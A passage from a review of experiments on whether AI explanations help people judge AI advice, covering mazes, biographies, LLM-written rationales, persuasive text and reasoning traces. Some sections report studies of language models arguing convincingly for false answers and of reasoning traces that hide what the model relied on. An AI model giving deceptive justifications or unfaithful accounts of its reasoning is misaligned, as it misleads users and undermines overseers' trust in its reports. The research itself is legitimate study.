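On the census records, recommendations made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not reliably improve accuracy further. On the criminal records, where the AI was right only 69% of the time, recommendations made no clear difference to accuracy, with or without explanations. People followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, but explanations did not noticeably help them do so. Explanations also didn't make people more confident or noticeably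 slower. Of the 200 people with AI help, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and four of those had explanations.

This is evidence against a large effect in either direction. Each group had 50 people, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so the result does not contradict Bansal and colleagues outright.

### Mazes in which a drawn route reduced overreliance

After these results, some researchers began to ask when explanations help instead of whether they help in general. Based on their cost-benefit model, Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to help when a task is laborious and the explanation is quick to check. In their five experiments, a total of 731 participants had to find the true exit of a maze among four candidates. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a route drawn on the maze, which went through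 a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Participants received no feedback after the practice phase.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people followed wrong recommendations about as often with the route as without it, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit on the medium-sized mazes. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the route reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised overall accuracy. These results suggest that the route helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones and did not just make them more suspicious. More suspicion alone would probably have lowered accuracy, because the AI was usually right.

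Overreliance depended on the form of the explanation. When the researchers wrote the route as a list ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, people overrelied more, about as much as with no explanation. The list contained the same information but was hard to follow square by square.

Two other versions made the AI's mistakes more obvious on the largest mazes. In one, which 16 people saw, the drawn route stopped where it hit a wall. This reduced overreliance compared with a recommendation alone, but was not clearly better than showing the full route. In the other, which 15 people saw, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed a wrong recommendation. This result shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong, but the colour change meant they hardly had to find the error themselves. A real system that could detect its own illegal moves would not need to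 recommend that exit.

In an experiment with 114 people on the largest mazes, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The drawn route seems to have made more difference than the larger reward. The estimated effects in the researchers' statistical models were 2.47 for the route and 0.93 for the reward.

The last experiment measured how much 76 people would pay for explanations. It offered them 100 credits for solving a maze without an explanation or a smaller sum for solving one with it, then adjusted the smaller sum until they were roughly indifferent. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. They valued explanations most where the cost-benefit model predicted they would, although the stakes were tiny, since 100 credits were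 worth ten cents at most.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance even when nothing forces people to think first. The size of the benefit in other settings is much less certain. In pilot studies, small changes such as adding a progress bar, giving the AI a name or stating its accuracy affected the results. The explanations were also perfect by design, because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route.

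### Biographies that were easy or hard to classify

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. In their experiment at LMU Munich, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI recommended one of the five. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against its answer.

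To measure difficulty, the researchers had participants classify some biographies without AI help and looked at how far they agreed. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Complete agreement gives a difficulty of 0. With five professions to choose from, random guessing gives an a of 0.2 and a difficulty of 1. The easiest biography in the analysis scored 0.1, with 92% of people giving the same answer, and the hardest scored 0.66, with 47% giving the same answer. A biography that led nearly everyone to the same wrong answer would also count as easy.

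The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. In a preliminary study, volunteers' most common answer for each biography had differed from the AI's, so people who agreed with the AI were probably following it rather than making the same mistake independently.

People followed the AI's wrong answers much more often on hard biographies than on easy ones. Explanations reduced this overreliance on the easy biographies but helped less as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with explanations agreed with the wrong answer slightly more often than people without them. The change in the effect of explanations as difficulty rose was statistically significant for agreement (p = 0.039), but the similar pattern for accuracy was not (p = 0.118).

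The evidence that explanations help on easy decisions is fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues had expected them to make no difference on those decisions. When they compared each group's answers with people's unaided answers, the increase in agreement with the AI when it was wrong did not differ significantly between the groups at any level of difficulty. The experiment offers more convincing evidence that highlighted words don't protect people from wrong advice on hard decisions.

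Ninety-one people completed an optional survey. Among those who had correctly rejected the AI's answer, people who had seen an explanation reported considering that answer slightly more than people who hadn't. The difference was borderline (p = 0.06), but it is weak evidence that the highlights made wrong answers more plausible even to people who rejected them.

### Routes expose errors that highlighted words do not

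The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because "hard" means something different in each. A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone who does the work will find the one right answer. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, and rereading it may not settle which answer is right.

The explanations also differ in how easily people can check them. Anyone can see when a route crosses a wall, but highlighted words don't let readers check the answer in the same way. Suppose the AI calls a surgeon a professor and highlights "university" and "lectures". Readers who have already understood that this person operates on patients for a living will see that the highlighted words are side details, while unsure readers will take them as good reasons to answer "professor".

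| Case | Finding an error without an explanation | What the explanation adds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Easy | Little | No clear change |
| Large maze | Possible but laborious | A visible collision with a wall | Lower |
| Clear biography | Easy for anyone who reads it | Words that look like weak evidence | Somewhat lower |
| Ambiguous biography | Hard, even with effort | Words that look like good evidence | Not lower |

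This explains the hard cases well, but not the easy ones. If people must already know the answer to use the highlights, they should not need the highlights to reject a wrong answer. That is apparently what happened on the small mazes, where the route made no difference. Perhaps some people didn't read the clear biographies properly and an oddly chosen highlight made them look again, though nobody has tested this directly. Even on the clear biographies, people chose the AI's wrong answer more often than they would have on their own.

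Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin that also supports the idea. Feature-based explanations improved reliance on a task that participants knew something about, but not on one they knew less about. The exception in Bansal's book reviews would also fit, if most people could recognise the AI's errors there. But Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlights showing which words or image regions influenced a prediction are less complete than a route through a maze, and that their results may not carry over to such highlights.

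The failure of the written routes adds the condition that an error must be easy to find, not just possible to find. A stronger test of the whole idea would use both kinds of explanation on the same task. For example, some participants could see highlighted words in an ambiguous biography, while others saw an entry from a register of surgeons that settled the question. If the register entry reduced overreliance on the same biographies where highlights failed, the reconciliation would be much better supported.

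### Wrong reasons for right answers

An AI can also give a bad reason for a good recommendation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied this by asking 160 people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. The explanations were short texts by the language model GPT-4o, not feature marks, but the experiment is useful here because it varied their quality while keeping the advice correct. An incorrect explanation might describe features of Art Deco in support of the answer "Art Nouveau".

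Participants classified 12 buildings by style with or without AI help, then six more with no help. Afterwards they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Group | Accuracy on the 12 buildings | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Recommendation only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
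| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Because the AI was always right, accuracy on the 12 buildings is the share of recommendations that people accepted. They accepted 86% of the recommendations when the reasons were incorrect, barely fewer than the 88% they accepted when there were no reasons. They could have opened a description of the three styles to check, but most probably knew too little about architecture to notice the errors.

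Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's knowledge, but the strength of the evidence depends on the comparison group. People shown incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people shown correct ones while the AI was helping (p = 0.021). Afterwards the gap was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.085). The group shown incorrect explanations was not significantly less accurate at either stage than people who saw only recommendations, though its descriptions of the styles were worse (p = 0.046). The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that people can accept the right answer and still learn something false from the reasons given for it. An ordinary measure of reliance would not detect this, because it would count those decisions as successes.

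### Opposing effects in the 2026 car-price experiment

Studies up to 2024 produced many null results and several explanations for them. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations could help and harm reliance at the same time. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. About half also saw how much a few features, such as the car's brand, had each contributed to the recommendation. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

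On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice lowered their accuracy overall.

Participants also rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the result. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the link between perceived transparency and harmful switches into three parts:

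- The direct link was −0.255, so transparency went with fewer harmful switches when trust and responsibility stayed the same.
- The link through trust in the AI's competence was +0.211.
- The link through holding the AI responsible was +0.217.

These add up to +0.173, so on balance people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues interpret this to mean that transparency helps people notice errors but also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible for the answer, and that these effects outweigh the benefit.

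The paper describes the effect as specific to harmful switches because none of the separate links to helpful switches was significant. However, the total link between transparency and helpful switches was +0.174, almost the same as for harmful ones. This looks more like a general readiness to follow the AI, or a lower criterion, than a particular tendency to follow bad advice.

The proposed mechanism also needs better evidence. Matschak and colleagues randomised only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility in a survey after the tasks, so people who had followed the AI may have decided afterwards that it was competent. Transparency was linked to fewer harmful switches only when the model held trust and responsibility constant. Without those controls, the correlation was positive. The correlation between explanations and harmful switches was only 0.105, too small to distinguish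 from chance with 200 people. The mechanism is a plausible reason why explanations so often appear to do nothing, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

### Long runs of similar tasks

Another objection to many of these experiments is that participants repeat the same task so many times that they may grow bored and click through. Participants in Bansal's experiment classified 50 reviews in a row, and those in Alufaisan's judged 50 records. If boredom did affect their answers, the experiments could exaggerate overreliance and give explanations little chance to work.

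Zhang, Tong and colleagues in the Munich group tested this in an earlier experiment, *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). They had 47 people classify 50 biographies with an AI that made one mistake in every five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In both groups, only some participants saw highlighted words.

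Overreliance generally rose as participants worked through the biographies, and they spent less time on each one. For people who did everything in one session without explanations, the fitted trend rises from about 47% in the first five biographies to about 60% in the last five. This supports the objection, but splitting the work into short sessions brought no clear improvement, and in one analysis the participants who worked that way overrelied more. They also complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been tedious in a different way. The rise could equally reflect growing trust in the AI, which might happen however the work was arranged.

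Tedium would distort the comparison between explained and unexplained advice only if it affected the two groups differently, for example if tired people stopped reading explanations. In the single session, overreliance was about the same with and without explanations. In the short sessions, where explanations should have been more likely to help, overreliance rose over time with them and fell slightly without them. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that fatigue had been hiding a benefit.

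Shorter experiments have not shown a consistent benefit either. The 2024 biography experiment gave people only 20 decisions with the AI, partly to avoid this problem, and highlights still did not help on the hard ones. A long series is also the realistic test for some jobs. A loan officer who handles 50 applications in a day, for example, has to use the explanations on all of them.

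## Experiments with explanations written by language models

For the law-school questions in their 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues condensed some explanations from a published test-preparation guide and wrote the rest themselves, because no program could produce reasonable ones. Language models now can. Chatbots usually follow their answer to a factual question with a paragraph of reasons, partly because people prefer longer replies and developers train the models on those preferences.

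Language models give reasons for their answers whether the answers are right or wrong, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed how easily a model can argue for either. To prepare an experiment, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 factual yes-or-no and either-or questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It produced a paragraph every time, and the paragraphs resembled its normal replies to the same questions. Only three of the 12 arguments for wrong answers were self-contradictory.

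An explanation written by a language model may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent it seems to people) from its faithfulness to the model's computation and its utility (whether it helps people do what they are trying to do). Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, but these are not necessarily faithful or useful.

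A reasoning trace can be unfaithful even though the model produces it before the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and warns researchers against assuming that it does. In tests reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), researchers put a hint about the answer into the question, and the models often followed the hint without mentioning it in the trace. Traces tend to be more faithful when the model can't get the answer without writing out the steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the text of traces with internal signs of when each of nine models had settled on an answer. The most common mismatch was that a model kept producing steps after it had settled.

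If Fok and Weld are right, an unfaithful reasoning trace can still be useful when people check its steps. The risk is that people will take the trace as a record of careful work and not check any of the steps.

### Persuasive and deceptive text

If explanations mainly persuade, text written to persuade should harm people's decisions more than neutral text does. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half judged from census records whether someone had a high income, as in Alufaisan's experiment, and half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. GPT-4o predicted the answers and was right about 70% of the time.

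In each task, one group of 40 saw only the prediction. Three other groups also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, and people could answer only when it was complete. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that it would fall with more persuasive text. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), and the persuasive style had a similar but borderline effect. Reliance dropped back with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. These results only partly supported the researchers' prediction that reliance would increase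 as the text became more persuasive.

Following a mostly correct AI more often should raise accuracy a little. If the AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong predictions alike by five percentage points, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss so small a gain. But an exploratory analysis suggests that people may have gained even less, because acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. A lower criterion would produce this pattern, possibly with some loss of discrimination as well.

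People also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive text, even though timing started only when the text was complete. They may have been thinking of counterarguments or rereading the text, but the extra time did not make them more accurate. With the two persuasive styles, 18 and 19 people out of 80 did better than the AI, compared with 24 who saw only predictions and 25 who saw neutral explanations. Chance could account for that difference.

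In Marusich's experiment, the model argued for its own answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied what happens when a model argues for an answer the researchers know is false. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), describes the experiment in full. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." for both true and false statements. Then 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without a reason, and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

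Without a reason, a verdict of "true" raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. A verdict of "false" without a reason lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. The reasons made the deception considerably stronger, but the verdict alone produced about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

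The better-known finding, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, is weaker evidence. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The difference may also partly reflect where people's ratings started, since someone who already rates a true headline as probably true can't raise that rating much when the AI agrees. More surprisingly, people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. This fits poorly with the dual-process account, which predicts that people in the habit of reflecting will catch more of the false arguments.

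### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

So far, explanations written by language models have made people agree with AI advice more often without helping them judge whether it is right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, found the same result on visual puzzles, but they found that explanations had a large benefit on logic questions.

Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of patterned panels with one missing, and the person chooses the missing panel from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the regions that had influenced an image-recognition model.

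| Step | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. It did not help them catch the AI's errors either, since when the AI was wrong, people were right in 34% of cases both before and after reading the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%, a change small enough to be chance.

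The order of the steps may have hidden some of the explanations' effect. People had already committed themselves twice before they saw the explanation, and many may have been unwilling to change their minds again. The figures for the last step also combine results for paragraphs and heat maps. The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that reasons can make people more confident in an answer they have already chosen.

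In the second experiment, 100 students were split into five groups of 20 and attempted ten hard puzzles. The group without AI help got 24.6% right. The group that saw the AI's answer got 53.5%, and the group that also saw a written explanation got 57.0%. Another group saw the probability that the AI assigned to each of the eight options, and got 60.5%. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so a student who accepted every answer would have scored 60%.

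Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, which is how often people chose the correct answer when the AI was wrong. This is a stricter measure than how often people rejected the AI's answer, because someone who rejects it can still choose another wrong one. Recovery was 16.2% (13 decisions) with written explanations and 37.5% (30 decisions) with probabilities. Each group made only 80 decisions on wrong AI answers.

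A more serious problem with the comparison is that the written explanations came with answers from Claude, while the probabilities came with answers from the image-recognition model. The researchers also chose the ten puzzles separately for each form of support, so that the AI would get exactly six right. People with written explanations may therefore have faced errors that were harder to spot regardless of the explanations.

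*The Persuasion Paradox* says that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. A later version of the paper, with a different title, reports that recovery did not differ significantly between the puzzle groups (p = .055) and concludes that no form of support was best on every task. The later interpretation fits the data better.

The third experiment used LSAT logic questions like those Bansal had used. Eighty students each answered ten questions and were shown ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Some students saw only the answers. Others also saw text written by the model, the expert explanations Bansal had used, or the model's stated probability for each choice.

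| Support | Right AI answers accepted | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the model's explanations accepted its right answers more often and also recovered from its wrong ones more often. A lower criterion for accepting advice cannot alone produce both effects. These readers were also the only group to do better than the AI alone. Probabilities were the most useful support on the puzzles, but they helped little here because the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer.

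With 20 people in each group, a few strong students could have inflated the gap, though 24 percentage points is a large gap to explain that way. The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, for both accuracy and recovery. Two different outcomes would hardly ever give identical values, so one is probably a copying error, and it is unclear whether the difference in recovery was significant.

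Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal task and that people struggle to translate a paragraph back into shapes. But the instructions to the two models also differed. The researchers asked Claude to explain only the puzzle answer it thought best, but asked ChatGPT to comment briefly on each of the four choices in the logic questions. The experiments can't separate the effects of the instructions, the task and the model, so it's unclear why the people who read the logic explanations did so well.

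### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text on the same task. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants judged whether each was correct. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

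There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The fourth saw a one-sided justification that a different model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

The share of wrong answers that people accepted, F, follows from accuracy A and the share of right answers they accepted, H. Because half of the answers were right, A = (H + 1 − F)/2, and so

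F = 1 + H − 2A

For the group that saw only answers, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or about 53%. The standard formulas give the table's values of d' and c from H and F.

| Output | H | Accuracy | F | d' | c | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 43.9% |
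| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

The paper also directly reports how often people accepted wrong answers, and those figures differ from the ones above by little more than a percentage point. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 54.0% when they saw a reasoning trace.

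According to Palod and colleagues, traces and justifications create false trust, which they define as the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. On this measure, the group with no explanation did worst and every kind of explanation lowered the share, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. This share falls whenever acceptance of right answers grows proportionally more than acceptance of wrong ones, even if people accept more of both. With the one-sided justification, people accepted five more wrong answers in every 100 but also 14 more right ones. Any evidence that explanations hide errors therefore has to come from F, which only the one-sided justification raised by more than a couple of points.

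People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') was higher in all four explained groups than with the answer alone, and slightly higher with the trace than with the two-sided text, although the paper presents the two-sided text as the only form that really improved it. The trace also shifted the criterion, making people much readier to say "correct", while people who read both sides stayed about as cautious as those who saw only the answer. Accuracy was 60.4% with both forms, but a bank that loses far more from a bad loan than from a lost customer would prefer the two-sided text.

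All of these results need testing in a larger experiment. Each group judged 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 53% and 47% is about six judgements and could easily be due to chance. The differences in d' are also uncertain. The increase in acceptance of right answers, from 61% to about 75% with a trace or a justification, is somewhat clearer.

Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided justifications helpful in 83% of cases, although another model had written them afterwards, and the actual traces in only 57%. They judged the answer correct 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but their judgments were right more often when they found it unhelpful (67% against 56%). Most of the unhelpful traces went with wrong answers, so a confusing trace was a useful warning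 and might help even someone who can't follow the science. A summary may remove some of that warning by tidying the text, which would fit its lower d'.

The format of a model's reasoning also affects whether people can find a mistake in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats. One was a plain chain of steps. Others began with a plan, split the problem into smaller ones, or filled in a general template. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the texts and asked people to find it.

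| Format | Overall preference | Planted error found at the right step | False alarms on sound text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The format that most people preferred was among the worst for finding errors. People also chose the version with smaller problems as the best for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap in false alarms rests on a handful of judgements. The gap of nearly 40 points in finding errors between the plain chain and the plan is more substantial, but the planted errors also differed between formats. The experiment measured whether people could find a faulty step when asked to look for one, and nobody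 gives that instruction to a loan officer reading a paragraph under "reject".

### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Kim and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who aren't looking for errors, using paragraphs that ChatGPT had written for right and wrong answers. They chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each of 308 people answered eight questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Theta's replies varied in whether the answer was right, whether the reply included a paragraph of explanation, and whether it included three links to sources.

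| Reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The d' and c values are calculated from the acceptance rates. A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is unsurprising because the questions were chosen so that the wrong answer sounds more likely than the right one.

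Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer, lowering the criterion by about a quarter of a unit with or without sources. They did not consistently change discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources improved discrimination and barely changed the criterion. People accepted more wrong answers when they saw both an explanation and sources than when they saw sources alone.

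Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation or sources, 71.4% of people said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28.2% when it included an explanation. Interest in asking more is closer to a measure of thinking than agreement is, because people who still have questions haven't yet treated the matter as settled. The drop could be harmless, since a one-line answer leaves out things that people would naturally ask about. But a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer lowered the share almost as much, from 65.3% to 27.6%. With sources alone, people were more inclined to ask further questions when the answer was wrong (47.1%) than when it was right (34.4%).

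Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. The minority who read the sources probably account for much of this effect, because links that only made answers seem more credible should have increased acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. In addition, 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with a source. The links in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots do not always supply links of that quality, and a bad source could support a bad answer.

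Some explanations contained contradictions. One gave "yes" as the answer to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues didn't control which ones, so the questions may have differed in other ways. But Danry found a similar pattern, in which belief in false headlines rose less when the AI's reason did not logically support its verdict, even if the reason was true.

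Kim's experiment left the evidence a click away on another website, while Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, included it in the task. They showed 208 people eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty, and two documents people could open with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so the experiment recorded their willingness to withhold an answer.

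Participants were far more likely to ask for more research when the verdict was wrong (64%) than when it was right (27%). Explanations did not significantly change this. In all three groups, d' works out to about 1.0, far higher than in any condition of Kim's experiment, although Kim's questions were chosen to mislead.

People used explanations in place of some of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the certainty. People who saw explanations did not accept noticeably more wrong verdicts as a result, so they may have been saving effort sensibly. Some also described catching the model's mistakes by comparing its explanation with the documents.

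Warren and colleagues take this to mean that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the documents. Without a group that had explanations but no documents, the results cannot show that the documents protected people. The option to "do more research" may also have helped, since it let people express doubt without committing to the opposite answer.

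### How far checkability explains the split

Most of these results fit the idea that an explanation helps when people can check it. A student's record doesn't settle whether he passed the course, so Marusich's readers couldn't check a fluent paragraph about him. In the picture puzzles, they could in principle check the paragraph against the panels, but they had to turn sentences back into shapes, much as people in the maze experiment had to follow a route written as a list of directions. The logic questions were easier to check because the argument, the choices and the comments were on the same screen in the same form. Contradictions are easier still to notice, because the reader needs only the explanation to see that something is wrong.

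However, the theory did not predict this pattern. Rationales increased acceptance of wrong answers on Kim's trivia questions and were associated with better recovery on Cohen's logic questions. Fok and Weld's sorting of earlier experiments suggests the reverse, because it classed rationales as verifiable for trivia but not for logic. The theory can be repaired for trivia. Readers can settle a question with a sentence from a trusted reference work, but they still have to check the same sentence if it comes from the model whose answer is in doubt. Kim's links gave readers a reference to check against, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On this view, whether readers can check an explanation depends on what else they have to compare it with, so the type of task alone is a poor guide.

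The results for expert explanations of the logic questions are harder to explain. In Bansal's experiment, people who read them did worse when the AI was wrong. In Cohen's, people who read explanations from the same collection recovered from 29 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 for those who saw only the AI's answer. The explanations were no easier to check in Cohen's experiment. Chance could explain the later result, and so could the participants, who were science and engineering students earning money for each correct answer. If the participants made the difference, then checkability also depends on the reader, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

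Miller's theory offers a rival explanation of Cohen's success. The comments on the logic questions covered all four choices, so readers could use them to compare answers as well as to check one. Palod's result with two-sided text also fits this explanation. Readers of that text could not verify the physics or the chemistry, yet they accepted the fewest wrong answers, perhaps because a stated objection reminded them that the answer could be wrong. Showing the logic comments for only the recommended choice would help to decide between the theories. If readers still recovered from the AI's errors as often, checkability would be the better explanation. If the benefit disappeared, it would have come from comparing the answers.

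## Measurements of whether people read and question AI advice

Researchers cannot tell from final answers whether Cohen's students compared all four choices on the logic questions or checked only the one the AI recommended. Some therefore record what people do before they answer: how long they spend on an explanation, where they look, whether they ask for reasons, and whether they can name another option.

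### Reading times and a hidden instruction

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that many participants had barely looked at them. Participants saw the grades, debts and family background of 15 Portuguese university students. They predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's recommendation, then answered again. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. The analysis covers 283 people, some of whom saw no explanation. The rest saw how much each fact had counted towards the recommendation, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

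For one student, the researchers hid an instruction in the bar chart or text that told people to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. People spent less than five seconds on 44.8% of the decisions they made after seeing the advice.

Spillner and colleagues warn against concluding that these people didn't take the task seriously. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI always agreed with the participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read further. The researchers also think they hid the instruction too well. Some participants may also have read it but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

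Final answers were right 75% of the time when people decided in under two seconds and 67% of the time when they took over 20 seconds. People probably decided fastest on the easy cases, so this difference doesn't mean that reading the explanation did harm.

People spent about 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice, and they almost never abandoned an answer that the AI shared (0.68% of cases). Spending less time when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save effort, but it also means people are least likely to read the explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake. In those cases, the explanation may be the only thing on the screen that could reveal the mistake.

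When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The form of the explanation was the strongest predictor of a switch.

| Explanation | Time on the second decision, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

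The paper describes the last column as how many times "as likely" people were to switch, but the figures are odds ratios, which sound larger than the change in probability. If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises the share to about 74%. That is still a large effect, but the estimate of 6.5 is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 22.

The comparison is also flawed because the two rounds of the study used different AIs. The groups with highlights and with no explanation took part in the first round, which used a scripted AI, and the groups with bar charts and texts took part in the second, which used a real statistical model. The jump in switching occurred between the rounds, so the change of AI may have caused some of it.

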